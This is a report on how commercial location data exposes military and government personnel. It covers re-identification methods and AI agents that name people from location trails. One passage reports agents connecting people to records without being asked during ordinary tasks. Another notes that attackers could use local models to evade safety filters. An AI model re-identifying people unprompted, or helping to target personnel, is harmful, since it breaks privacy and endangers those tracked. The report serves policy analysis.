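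The Trump administration kept the rule, which dates from the last week of the Biden presidency, and by mid-2026 it was affecting cars already sold in the United States. Ford asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, whose American-developed software is installed in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Volvo Cars, which is majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely, received an authorisation in May.

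Polestar, which has the same majority owner, did not. The company said in June that it would have to stop selling in the United States from model year 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles*). It was refused even though it builds one of its models in South Carolina (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). Commerce does not publish its decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell why the two companies fared differently.

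Congress may go further. A Senate committee approved the Connected Vehicle Security Act in July, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026), and leaders of the two chambers agreed on a version in early December. The bill would ban the import, manufacture and sale of Chinese vehicles for 15 years, and Commerce could extend the ban five years at a time, Stumpf reported in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. The ban would start on 1 January 2027, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). The House is due to vote in the week of 7 December 2026, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority there. Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor, called Chinese-made cars "rolling data collection devices" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral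 Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). But the sponsors' statements there are far more about jobs and subsidies than data, and the bill is at least as much a measure to protect American industry as one to protect data.

BIS said it was worried that Beijing or Moscow could compel a company to hand over data or allow remote access to cars on American roads. Banning the company's cars and software addresses that worry directly. It also covers manufacturers that collect the data themselves, which a rule on data sales would miss because they have no need to buy it.

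The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule does not restrict ordinary commercial sales of data from American cars. A GM car with wholly American software complies with the rule, and would have complied even while GM was sending the car's position to Wejo every three seconds. The Justice Department's Data Security Program is the rule meant to cover a broker's later sale of those records to a Chinese buyer.

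### Cars on military sites

In February 2026, Poland's general staff banned Chinese-made cars from all secure military facilities, after reports the month before that some bases were already turning them away. It also barred personnel from connecting their work phones to such cars, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland bans Chinese cars from military bases* (2026).

Poland's ban on Chinese-made cars at military sites still lets them enter if specified functions are off and the site's other security conditions are met, according to Reuters' *Poland bars Chinese-made cars from military sites over data security fears* (2026). The ban exempts hospitals, libraries and other publicly accessible military buildings, as well as the armed forces' own vehicles.

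Help Net Security's *Poland restricts Chinese-made cars at protected military sites* reports that the rules also apply to other vehicles with devices that can record position, images or sound. That could include many Western cars. The broader scope makes sense because a German or American car parked inside a base also sends data to its manufacturer. The Polish army cited a risk analysis, and the coverage mentions no incident in which a car leaked information.

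Congress asked Central Command, which leads American forces in the Middle East, whether any government vehicles there were sending location data to their manufacturers. Central Command answered in writing on 14 April, during the war with Iran, and Senator Wyden's office (2026) published the answers. Central Command did not say whether any vehicles were sending the data, and deferred to the individual services because they hold the vehicle contracts.

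The headquarters responsible for the troops' safety could not, or would not, rule out that the vehicles were reporting their positions, though its answer doesn't show that they were. In May, Wyden and 13 other members of Congress followed up by asking the Pentagon more broadly whether its contracts limit what vendors may collect from personnel and facilities, and whether they forbid vendors to pass it on or sell it.

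### Fitness trackers

A fitness watch or app records a run as a series of positions and times. Many watches have their own satellite receiver, so they keep recording when the phone is in a locker. The two best-known military cases involve Strava, an app for sharing workouts.

In November 2017 Strava published a world map of where its users had exercised. The following January an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that military bases were visible on it. Tracks in Western cities blended together, but in parts of Afghanistan and Syria, where few local people used the app, the jogging routes of foreign troops stood out. Some traced a base's perimeter or the paths between its buildings. Because the map merged activity over a long period and had no names or dates, it could show where people on a base habitually moved, but not who they were or when they would next be there.

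In the second case, which Marino recounts in *Commercial location data and military exposure*, a French naval officer used Strava to record a run on the deck of the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* in March 2026. The shared activity revealed the carrier's position in the middle of the Mediterranean. The ship can make about 27 knots, so a day later it could be more than 600 nautical miles away, but an officer who shared a run every morning would reveal its new position each day.

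Nobody bought the data in either case. Strava put its map online for free, and the officer's run was available because the app had shared it. In the ODNI panel's terms, both are publicly available information but not CAI, even though Marino opens an article about commercial location data with the carrier. A ban on sales to hostile states would therefore not have hidden the ship, but a stricter privacy setting on the officer's account or an order to leave the watch below deck could have.

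## How are location records turned into a pattern of life, and what does AI change?

To turn a broker's file into a pattern of life, an analyst cleans the records, finds the places where a phone stopped, works out which are home and work, looks for other devices that travel with the phone, picks out unusual days, predicts where it will go next, and attaches a name to it. Researchers could do most of this before today's AI existed. Language models have made the most difference to attaching a name, which used to need the most human labour.

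Suppose a buyer holds one week of records, 412 rows, from the phone recorded at the Pentagon at 7:52 on a Tuesday morning. The phone, the week and the owner are invented for this example.

### Cleaning the records

Some of the rows are useless. Suppose 52 are duplicates, because two suppliers sold the same readings. Another 18 put the phone at a single spot in central Washington, because an app estimated its location from an IP address alone. Seven place it in Frankfurt for four minutes on Saturday afternoon, which suggests copied or faked records. That leaves 335 rows.

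| Day | Rows left | Where the phone stopped, besides the house in northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 61 | Pentagon 7:48–16:35, supermarket 17:05–17:30 |
| Tuesday | 58 | Pentagon 7:52–16:40 |
| Wednesday | 9 | One reading at the Pentagon at 11:15 |
| Thursday | 55 | Pentagon 7:55–13:10, clinic 13:45–14:40 |
| Friday | 49 | Pentagon 7:50–15:30, school 15:55–16:10 |
| Saturday | 63 | Sports field 9:30–11:15, another house 18:30–23:10 |
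| Sunday | 40 | Church 10:00–11:15 |

Brokers know about these faults. *Gravy's Location Data Forensics*, a page on Gravy Analytics' website, lists positions estimated from cell towers or IP addresses, which the company considers too rough for counting visitors. It also lists clusters of signals that suggest spoofing (faked positions) and fraud with replayed or duplicated device records. The page is a seller's account of its own quality checks, so it doesn't show how much bad data gets through.

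An analyst who has deleted the bad rows still can't recover missing ones. The invented phone has only nine rows on Wednesday, which aren't enough to show whether its owner worked a full day. Academic researchers usually avoid this problem by excluding people with few records. *Job loss disrupts individuals' mobility and their exploratory patterns* (2024) used phone locations from the data company Cuebiq and kept only people with readings in at least five hours of each day. A foreign intelligence service interested in one particular officer can't replace that officer with someone who has better data.

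*Location-Based Service (LBS) Data Quality Metrics and Effects on Mobility Inference* (2024) found that the quality of phone data from the Boston area differed between demographic groups, and that gaps in the data biased the number of stops a researcher would infer. Different sellers can also give different pictures of the same place. Zafonte (2026), of California's fish and wildlife department, compared data from four commercial vendors in three case studies of outdoor recreation. The vendors' data showed inconsistent patterns over space and time and correlated inconsistently with on-site counts. A buyer with only one vendor's data could not see how it differed from the others'.

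### Stops, home and workplace

A stop is a series of location readings that stay close together for a minimum time. The job loss researchers counted a stop whenever a phone stayed within a 65-metre radius for at least five minutes, then merged nearby stops into a single place.

These settings affect which stops are found. Each outer wall of the Pentagon is about 280 metres long, so an owner who crosses the building for a meeting can leave the 65-metre circle without going outside. In *Garden city* (2024), a simulated dataset for testing such methods, a common method for finding stops, used with sparse records and a fine setting, missed a stop at a large location entirely or split it into two shorter ones. A looser setting risks merging neighbouring buildings.

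The next step labels the stop where the phone spends its nights as home and the stop where it spends its working days as work. For the invented phone, these are the house in Virginia and the Pentagon. This step needs no AI, but it mislabels people who work nights. It also tells an analyst little about a soldier who lives in barracks, because home and work are on the same base.

### Phones that move together

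If a second phone spends every night at the same house and is at the same church on Sunday, it probably belongs to a member of the family. Thousands of phones are also at the Pentagon on Tuesday morning, so that overlap means very little. The Saturday dinner is more revealing. If two of the other phones at the dinner also spend their weekdays at the Pentagon, their owners may be colleagues who are also friends, though they could equally be neighbours who barely know each other.

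Flynn and colleagues described how analysts in Iraq built such links by watching hundreds of hours of video. Location data allows the same comparison with a database query. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* measured how well these overlaps predict a person's movements. The researchers separated a person's social contacts from strangers who tended to arrive at the same places at about the same time. Contacts' movements could provide up to 94% of the predictability in a person's own record, and strangers' combined movements contained up to 85% of the predictive information. Both figures are upper limits, but an officer who leaves the phone at home may still be partly predictable from the phones of a spouse and friends.

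### Days out of character

An analyst can't tell from one week of data whether the Thursday clinic visit was unusual. Several months of data would show that the visit happens every other week and that the nine days in Germany were not part of the routine.

Software can make this comparison for many people at once. *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) applies a statistical technique for sorting documents into topics to people's days. It divides each person's day in a national travel survey of 264,234 Americans into time slots, labels each slot with an activity, such as work or education, and finds six templates, including a nine-to-five working day, a student's day and a day at home. Each person has a usual mixture of these templates. The software uses the person's history to predict the next day's mixture, then scores how far the actual day departs from it. Because it looks at activities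 rather than places, it can flag an unusual day spent entirely at familiar addresses.

The researchers had no real examples of strange days to test this on, so they made their own by replacing a day in someone's record with another day from the same person or from somebody else. They used records of 70 real people in Beijing and 200,000 simulated ones in Los Angeles. It is hard to know how well the result applies to the days a foreign service would care about, such as those in the week before a secret deployment.

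*Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, arranges months of movement as an image, with days along one side and times of day along the other, and trains an image-style model to find anomalies. The model's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of flagged people who really are anomalous, averaged across strict and loose settings. On a simulated Los Angeles where 0.47% of people had planted anomalies, the model scored 0.65, compared with 0.0047 for random flagging, but many of its flags were still wrong. It scored 1.00 on one simulated Tokyo dataset, but about 46% of the people there were anomalous, so random flagging would have scored 0.46.

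### Predicting the next place

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known measurement of how predictable people's movements are. It used three months of billing records for 50,000 mobile phone users, chosen from about 10 million. The records listed the nearest phone tower for each call, which located the caller to an area of about three square kilometres on average.

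The researchers measured the uncertainty about each person's next hourly location in bits, a quantity called entropy. If typical users had chosen at random among the places they visited, the uncertainty would have been about six bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. Once the researchers took account of how often, and in what order, people visited their places, it fell to 0.8 bits, or fewer than two places. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, turns this into a ceiling on prediction:

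S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

Here S is the entropy, N is the number of places, Π is the highest success rate any method could reach, and H(Π) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event that happens with probability Π. With S at 0.8 and N at 64, Π is about 0.93. Π was close to 0.93 for nearly everyone, including people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

The researchers predicted people's movements with about 70% accuracy, not 93%, by guessing that a person would be wherever they had most often been at that hour of the week. This simple rule was right about 90% of the time at night and was least accurate around lunchtime and between 6 and 7 p.m. For the invented phone, it predicts the Pentagon at 10 on a Tuesday morning and the house at 3 a.m.

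Both numbers have limitations. The location of a typical user was unknown in about 70% of hours, so the researchers had to estimate the entropy of a complete record from a partial one. They also chose frequent callers and dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps. At a scale of three square kilometres, a correct guess could cover both the Pentagon and the shops nearby, which is precise enough for city planning but not for choosing a building.

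Recent models learn which places tend to follow which, roughly as a language model does with words. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of how much such models memorise about the people in their training data, they often exceed 80–90% accuracy on city datasets. Accuracy is much lower on other data. *TraXion* (2026) tested a model on Foursquare and Gowalla records from Tokyo, Stockholm and Austin, which cover only visits that users chose to announce. The model ranked likely next places better than competing models did, but going by the reported margins, the right place was among its top ten predictions only about a fifth to half of the time. It was also worse than a competing model built on a language model at predicting when the visit would happen. People rarely announce routine stays such as a night at home, so these records leave out the easiest predictions. An accuracy figure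 therefore means little unless the reader knows how much of the data is sleep and office hours.

Language models have helped here less than one might expect. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Mobility Analytics with Semantic Location Tokenization* (2025), systems that used a language model with no extra training did slightly worse than several specialised models, while a language model trained on movement data did better. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the appeal of language models to their general knowledge, such as what a clinic or a stadium is for. It also found that many models that predict a person's next place transfer badly between cities because they learn a fixed list of places.

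Progress in predicting movement in cities a model wasn't trained on may matter more to a foreign service than a few points of accuracy. *MoveFM-R* (2025) combined a movement model with a language model, trained it on three cities and tested it on a fourth. In Chicago, Seattle and Washington, it outperformed an older model, DeepMove, without any local training, even though DeepMove had trained on each city's full data. A buyer with a small file for one town could apply patterns learned from other cities.

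Some movements remain hard to predict with any model. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, a study of precise location records from more than 400 people, found that trips to new places and to places visited only once were key limits on accuracy. An officer's first visit to an embassy is therefore harder to predict than the officer's commute. For someone whose commute is as regular as the invented owner's, the counting rule from 2010 would probably do nearly as well as the newest model.

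### How few points single out a phone

A phone's trail is also close to unique, so it is possible to find the right phone in a huge file. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of records for 1.5 million people that gave each person's location by the hour and the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. Uniqueness fell slowly as the data got coarser, at roughly the one-tenth power of resolution, so on that rule data ten times coarser is only about a fifth less unique.

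Critics objected that uniqueness would vanish in larger datasets, and one estimate put it at about 1% in a file of some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the method behind that estimate in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*. Using a sample of 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. Their own model, extrapolating from one million people, suggested that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. They could prove a lower bound of only 22% for four points and 87% for five.

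The 2013 result describes a search that starts from a known person, because someone must already know four places and times where that person was. A foreign service might get these from a conference programme, a dated photograph or an agent who watched the person arrive. It could then find the one phone that was at all four and see where else it went. Starting from an unknown phone and identifying its owner is a separate, harder problem.

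Sellers can try to protect the people in a file by disguising its coordinates and dates. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, undid such a disguise on a public dataset of 100,000 people in Japan, whose publisher had replaced real positions and dates with relative ones. They compared where people were concentrated in the data with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, and Nagoya matched. The weekly rhythm and five holidays fitted only one starting date, 15 September 2019, which put a sharp drop in activity on the day of Typhoon Hagibis. They used ordinary statistics and no language model. They also tried three ways of protecting the data properly, and each left much of the structure exposed unless it distorted the data so badly that most of the value was lost.

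### From a phone to a name

Entity resolution means deciding which records in different datasets belong to the same person, device or organisation. For the invented phone, it means deciding that the phone located at the house overnight, a name in the property register and a name on a staff page all belong to the same person.

John Krumm, a co-author of *IBAD*, tried an early version of this in 2007. He inferred the homes of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS records, looked them up in a free online telephone directory, and got the right name for about 5% of the drivers. The tools of the time were poor. Software that turned coordinates into addresses picked the right house for only 1.2% of readings, and the directory had no listing for 43% of the drivers' addresses. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) used his study as its point of comparison.

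Thees and colleagues gave the task to AI agents, meaning language models that can search the web and carry out several steps on their own. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial phone records around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. The agents received only the coordinates and access to public web sources.

The researchers concluded from a manual review that public information was enough to name 25 of the 43. The agents correctly named 18 of those 25 (72%), and for two more they found the right household but not the right person. Of the 19 names they gave, one was wrong. Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes without human supervision.

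These numbers come from a small test in a country with unusually helpful records. A Swiss federal register shows how many dwellings a building has, which helped the agents judge when an address had too many homes to identify one resident. People in a public residential register were easier to identify than those with little presence online. The artificial records were modelled on a real broker's file but weren't matched to it statistically, and real location readings may be noisier. On the other hand, the agents did not use people-search services, which are easy to find in the United States. Real trails also include leisure stops, such as a Saturday visit to a sports field, that could help confirm a name.

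Other experiments suggest that the ability is not specific to maps. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on film ratings that Netflix once published without names. They gave the agents a few of one person's ratings, with errors added, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records was that person's. With ratings for only two films, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0–60.2% for a matching method from 2008. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, no better than the older method. With eight films, all of them were right at least 97% of the time.

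In another test, Ko and colleagues chose 40 search histories rich in local or professional detail from a log that AOL had released. An agent with web access identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues report that an agent identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News from their posts, a task that would take a human investigator hours.

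Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes connect a person to a record without being asked. In a controlled test with invented cases, Claude 4.5 did so in 16 of 20 while working on an ordinary analysis task. Instructing the agents to respect privacy reduced this, but they then did the task somewhat less well.

### What AI adds

People who argue that AI changes the threat usually say that it works at larger scale, combines different kinds of sources, lets analysts ask questions in plain language, and saves them time. The evidence is strongest for the time savings, but even that evidence is incomplete.

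In the Swiss study, Thees and colleagues did not time a person doing the same work. They relied on their informal impression and on an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which language models guessed personal details from short texts about 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster than people did. They also did not run an ordinary program against the same modern directories, so the rise from Krumm's 5% to their 42% of all volunteers can't be credited to AI alone. Better address software and much more information on the web account for some of the rise. The data also differed, since Krumm used drivers' real records while the Swiss volunteers' records were artificial.

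Still, the agents do seem to save labour. Reporters have linked phones in commercial files to their owners by hand, including in the German phone dataset, but each one took time. All 43 Swiss runs finished in a day, four at a time. At the same price, running the agents on 10,000 phones would cost about $22,400. They are untested at that scale, and public directories limit automated access, while the AI companies' safety filters might block the work. Thees and colleagues think an attacker could plausibly use models on its own computers for the structured parts of the job. Those models would leave no record with an AI company.

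The film-rating test is the most useful evidence on using plain language. The 2008 method depended on hand-tuned rules for how far a date or a rating could be off, while Ko and colleagues gave the agents only a general description of what to compare. This lowers the skill needed to ask a hard question of a large file, but some skill is still required. The Swiss team had to refine its instructions on six test records before the agents could work alone.

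The agents combined sources by linking coordinates to registers, company websites and social media. Images are likely to be added next, since other researchers have shown that models can work out where someone took an ordinary selfie. But none of these experiments combined a phone's location trail with photographs of its owner, or with the financial and health files that brokers sell. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in 2025 and early 2026, so current success rates may already be higher.

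AI changes little about the rest of the sequence. Finding stops, home and workplace still means counting location readings, and a language model can't supply readings that no app sent.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good method makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a file lists 10,000 phones that passed near a military site in one month, and 200 of them belong to staff. If software flags 90% of the staff phones and only 5% of the others, it flags 180 staff phones and 490 of the 9,800 others. Those 490 might belong to delivery drivers, people visiting family, or commuters who use the road outside. About 27% of the 670 flagged phones belong to staff.

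The general formula, with p for the share of staff in the file, h for the share of staff flagged and f for the share of others flagged, is:

share of flags that are right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Because p is only 2% here, the 5% of other phones flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of staff phones flagged correctly. The share of staff in the list is still over 13 times that in the original file. A court would be wrong to rely on the list, but it might be good enough for a foreign service that plans to send all 670 owners a fraudulent job offer.

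Extra data can raise the 27% in several ways.

| Change to the example | Staff flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| False flags fall from 5% to 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| A second, independent sign, found in 80% of flagged staff and 10% of the other flagged phones | 144 | 49 | 75% |
| The file shrinks to 1,000 phones, still with all 200 staff | 180 | 40 | 82% |

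Several months of records would reduce mistaken flags, since a driver who delivers once a week has a different pattern from someone who arrives every weekday. Precise coordinates would exclude phones that only passed by on the road. A second sign could be time at another base, nights in military housing, or a match with a broker's list of service members like those the Duke team bought, which contained errors.

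The second sign helps this much only if it is independent of the first. A contractor who runs the canteen arrives every weekday and may also visit other bases, so they could show both signs without knowing any secrets.

AI also helps here by making it cheap to identify phone owners. Following up all 670 flags at the Swiss price would cost about $1,500, and for some of the people identified, a public job title would show whether they worked at the site. Before AI agents, having to check 490 false leads could have made the exercise not worth doing. Many phone owners would still be unidentified, particularly people in barracks or large apartment blocks.

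Missing and out-of-date records cause errors that checking flags will not reveal. If the file covered only one American in 27, like the one the *New York Times* obtained, 200 staff phones could represent a workforce of roughly 5,400, and the other 5,200 people would be missing from it. Old records can lead to the wrong name, since a family that lived at an address last year may have sold the house and moved to another posting.

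These errors matter less to someone planning a strike, who often doesn't need names, as long as the data is recent and visitors' records don't obscure those of the staff.

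## What have reporters and researchers found in broker data?

Since 2016, a defence contractor, several newsrooms and a NATO research centre have tested what real commercial data reveals. The contractor and the newsrooms found phones at places that governments try to protect, including American bases, and reporters traced some of them to named people. The tests differ widely in how much data each team had, how it got the data, and how well it could check who was carrying the phones.

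### American phones at a Syrian cement factory

In 2016 PlanetRisk, a US defence contractor, was building a tool to track refugees from Syria to Europe and the United States, using location data from weather, games and dating apps. It hoped to sell the tool to American counterterrorism and intelligence officials. Its staff noticed that they could also track American soldiers, Tau reported in *The Ease of Tracking Mobile Phones of U.S. Soldiers in Hot Spots*, a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article that drew on interviews with former employees. According to 9to5Mac, which quotes the article at length, phones from military facilities in the United States had passed through countries such as Canada or Turkey and then gathered at the abandoned Lafarge cement factory in northern Syria. US special operations forces and their allies were using the factory as a staging area. In 2016 a contractor briefed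 Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the military's most secretive units, on how phones could be tracked from US bases to the factory.

The analysts didn't need names for this, because the combination of places was unusual. Most of the 670 flagged phones in the earlier example belonged to people such as delivery drivers and commuters, who pass a base for ordinary reasons. Hardly any of them would also visit a disused factory in a war zone.

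The PlanetRisk story depends on the memories of former employees, but the *Journal* also ran its own test with commercial data from 2017 and 2018. Its reporters worked in the opposite direction, starting with phones at the factory and finding the same devices at Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, at a base in Kuwait and at private homes in the United States, according to Popular Science's *Smartphone location data still poses a real security risk for the military*. That direction is probably more useful to a foreign intelligence service, since a home address can lead to a name. The *Journal* said only that the owners "appeared to be" special operators and other military personnel, which it inferred from where the phones went. The data was about three years old when the article came out, so the test couldn't show whether anyone could have found the troops while they were still in Syria.

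### The New York Times file

The *New York Times* file of more than 50 billion location points came from a random sample taken in 2016 and 2017. Thompson and Warzel (2019), in *Twelve Million Phones, One Dataset, Zero Privacy*, reported that it showed people's movements through several large cities, including Washington and New York. The file averages about 4,200 points for each of its 12 million phones. That is nearly six a day if the sample covered every day of both years, and more if it covered only some months.

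The reporters wrote in a follow-up article that they needed only minutes and some public information to follow President Trump's movements. Benton Institute's *How to Track President Trump* quotes their explanation that someone in Trump's entourage was carrying a phone whose apps shared its location. A president's engagements are public, so anyone with the file can look for phones that were present at several of them. De Montjoye and colleagues described this kind of search, in which a few known places and times single out one phone. A general who never carries a phone may therefore still be traceable through an aide who does.

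The *Times* got its file from people who were not authorised to share it, so the articles are good evidence of what a location company held but weaker evidence of what a stranger could buy.

*Data Brokers and Security* (Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats, 2020) describes how researchers at a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia approached several brokers and bought consumer data from an analytics company. They then had a "red team", people playing the part of an attacker, work out how to exploit it. The experiment was closer to the Duke study than to the phone-tracking tests, because it dealt with consumer data in general.

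### A free sample of phones in Germany

The most detailed test involving American bases used a file from Datastream Group, a broker in Florida. A reporter at netzpolitik.org found the company through Datarade, a Berlin marketplace for data sellers and buyers that takes a commission. He filled in Datarade's form with his real name and his newsroom's address. After a brief phone call, Datastream gave him 3.6 billion location records for free, according to The Record's *US company's geolocation data transaction draws intense scrutiny in Germany*. The records covered phones in Germany in late 2023 and included about 11 million advertising IDs.

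The file was a preview of a subscription that Datastream offered for about $14,000 a month. *How data brokers sell our location data and jeopardise national security* (Meineck and Dachwitz, 2024) reports that the subscription would continuously supply new locations from millions of phones around the world, "almost in real time".

Netzpolitik.org and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) published their first findings, which focused on German officials, in July 2024. By comparing one phone's nighttime and daytime locations, they identified an employee of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, at an office whose staff rarely admit to working there. The employee also regularly visited American bases.

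Staff at the domestic intelligence agency's headquarters must hand in their phones on arrival, but the reporters still found many location readings in the car parks and at the entrances. They used the data to trace one regular visitor home, learned the person's name, and then found social media profiles that gave a rough age, education, family situation, hobbies and holiday photographs. Handing in the phone may have hidden what this person did inside, but the data still showed the drive to and from work.

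WIRED and the two German newsrooms then published a joint investigation of American and NATO bases in November 2024. They found up to 12,313 devices at or near at least 11 US military sites. Sherman quotes their counts for three bases. The last two columns of the table are averages calculated from those counts, assuming the file covers 60 days.

| Base | Location readings | Devices | Readings per device | Readings at the base per day |
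|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchel Air Base | 38,474 | up to 189 | about 204 | about 640 |
| Grafenwöhr Training Area | 191,415 | up to 1,257 | about 152 | about 3,200 |
| Ramstein Air Base | 164,223 | nearly 2,000 | about 82 | about 2,700 |

Büchel reportedly holds up to 15 American nuclear weapons in underground bunkers. The reporters wrote that the data from the base would let someone map its main entrances and exits and its busiest areas, and follow people from the base into their private lives. US troops have trained Ukrainian soldiers on Abrams tanks at Grafenwöhr.

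The reporters tracked four of the nearly 2,000 phones at Ramstein to brothels. A foreign service looking for someone to blackmail may need only one. Other phones went to the base's elementary and high schools, which the children of military personnel attend.

A phone on one of these bases may belong to a German employee, a contractor, a visitor or a teenager rather than an American soldier. For some purposes this doesn't matter. heise online's *Media research* raises the possibility that a foreign service would use the data to recruit tradespeople who have access to sensitive areas. A German electrician at Ramstein, whose phone is probably not a "U.S. device" under American rules, would be a good candidate.

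### How thin the German data was

The 3.6 billion readings cover 11 million advertising IDs, an average of about 327 per ID. Meineck and Dachwitz say the readings span two months, which works out to between five and six a day per ID. *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel* (Cox and Mehrotra, 2025) gives the period as one month, which would double the rate to about 11. Two months is more likely to be right, since that figure comes from the newsroom that received the file, and The Record also reports eight weeks.

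The invented phone at the Pentagon had 335 usable rows in one week. The average ID in Germany had about that many in two months, so even if each day's readings fell in different hours, its location would be unknown more than three-quarters of the time. In practice the gaps are longer because readings come in bursts. Some coordinates in the file were recorded only milliseconds apart, so one phone could produce hundreds of readings during a short drive and none for the next week.

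The file's errors make the true average number of daily readings per phone hard to know. Meineck and Dachwitz found that some IDs and timestamps were wrong, and they believe the file covers fewer than 11 million phones. If half the IDs were invented but every reading was genuine, the real phones would average about 11 readings a day over the two months. If someone instead copied real readings and attached them to invented IDs, the average would stay the same and the file would cover fewer people than advertised. Germany has about 84 million people, so even 11 million genuine phones would leave out more than six residents in seven.

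Sparse location data can be enough to find a person's home. Over 60 nights, a phone that reports its position on only one night in five will give a location at the same house about a dozen times. But the data usually can't provide a full timetable of one person's day, including when they left a particular building and where they stopped on the way.

The data show much more about a whole base than about a single phone. Each phone reports rarely, but Büchel's 640 or so readings a day come to about 27 an hour, so an observer could start to see when the base is busy. Phones seen at Büchel averaged about 204 readings each inside the base, more than at Grafenwöhr or Ramstein. This suggests that many of them belonged to people who lived or worked there, though a few very active phones could also raise the average.

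### Where the German data came from

Nobody has established how Datastream got the records. When Senator Ron Wyden's office asked, Datastream said it had obtained them legitimately from Eskimi, an advertising technology firm in Lithuania. Eskimi's chief executive, Vytautas Paukstys, said the firm had never had a commercial relationship with Datastream and was not a data broker. A spokesperson added that Eskimi had not given or sold Datastream location data on military personnel, or any other data from Germany or Europe.

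Datastream's lawyer, M. Seth Lubin, told reporters that the company had lawfully obtained the data from a third party, which he would not name because of a confidentiality agreement. He called the reporters' analysis reckless and misleading. He also said that the data was for digital advertising and that Datastream had never intended it for resale, which is hard to reconcile with a free sample meant to attract subscribers at $14,000 a month.

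Eskimi was part of Google's Authorized Buyers programme, whose members can bid in Google's advertising auctions. Membership gave Eskimi a possible source of phone data, but it isn't evidence that the firm sold any. Cox and Mehrotra thought the data had probably come from code inside apps rather than from auctions. Lithuania's data protection authority told reporters in early 2025 that it was gathering information but was not investigating the firm.

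WIRED changed its headline after publication to reflect Eskimi's denial. Sherman's 2026 commentary for CSIS is less careful, presenting the sale by a Lithuanian company as the journalists' finding. The journalists found only a letter in which Datastream made that claim.

Settling the dispute would show which companies a government needs to regulate. If the records came from a bidder in the auctions, stricter rules for American brokers would not stop the leak at its source. If app makers supplied them through embedded code, removing a Lithuanian bidder would not stop it.

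### Later tests in Europe

In January 2025 the same group of newsrooms reported on another free file from an American broker, with 380 million locations from 137 countries. The locations were linked to about 40,000 apps. The reporters used the file to find a user of the gay dating app Grindr in Norway who had been determined not to be found, according to *Databroker Files*, netzpolitik.org's page for the series.

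In *Targeting the EU* (November 2025), Dachwitz, Meineck and colleagues analysed two free samples that together held 278 million locations in Belgium from a few weeks in 2024 and 2025. The newest data dated from July 2025, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*. The samples included about 9,600 readings from 543 devices at NATO's headquarters, 5,800 from 756 devices in the European Parliament, and 2,000 from 264 devices at the headquarters of the European Commission.

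That is about 18 readings per device at NATO and about eight at each of the other two, far fewer than at the bases in Germany. The team still found the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. The reporters could tell where one top official's office was in the Commission building and that the official's drive to work took about 20 minutes. Single-household homes with a name on the doorbell were the easiest to match to a person. The team also used telephone directories and personal websites.

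Dachwitz and colleagues checked their results with the people concerned. Two of the EU staff confirmed that the locations matched their home, their workplace and their movements in Brussels. The data also showed where a journalist at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* lived and had been on holiday. Shubham Kaushik, who works for a digital rights group, gave the reporters her advertising ID, and they found a single reading for it. A person can therefore be in a broker's file without the buyer learning anything about their routine.

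The samples from Belgium contained 2.6 million advertising IDs. The reporters warned that the number of real phones could be lower, because brokers sometimes add fake IDs to real locations to make a file look bigger. They found the same problem in the German file, which is a reason to treat every device count in these investigations as a maximum.

NATO replied that it knew about the risk and had taken steps to reduce it, but would not say what they were. It also asked the reporters not to connect any phone at its headquarters with a named person or another location. NATO was evidently concerned about how the data could be used, but it did not say that anyone hostile had used it that way.

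A broker gave the French television investigative programme *L'Œil du 20 heures* a free package of more than a billion GPS points from across France and offered full access for a few thousand euros a month, according to nachrichten.fr's *TrackingFiles*. The report concerns the movements of military personnel, diplomats and politicians.

### Is data from American bases still on sale?

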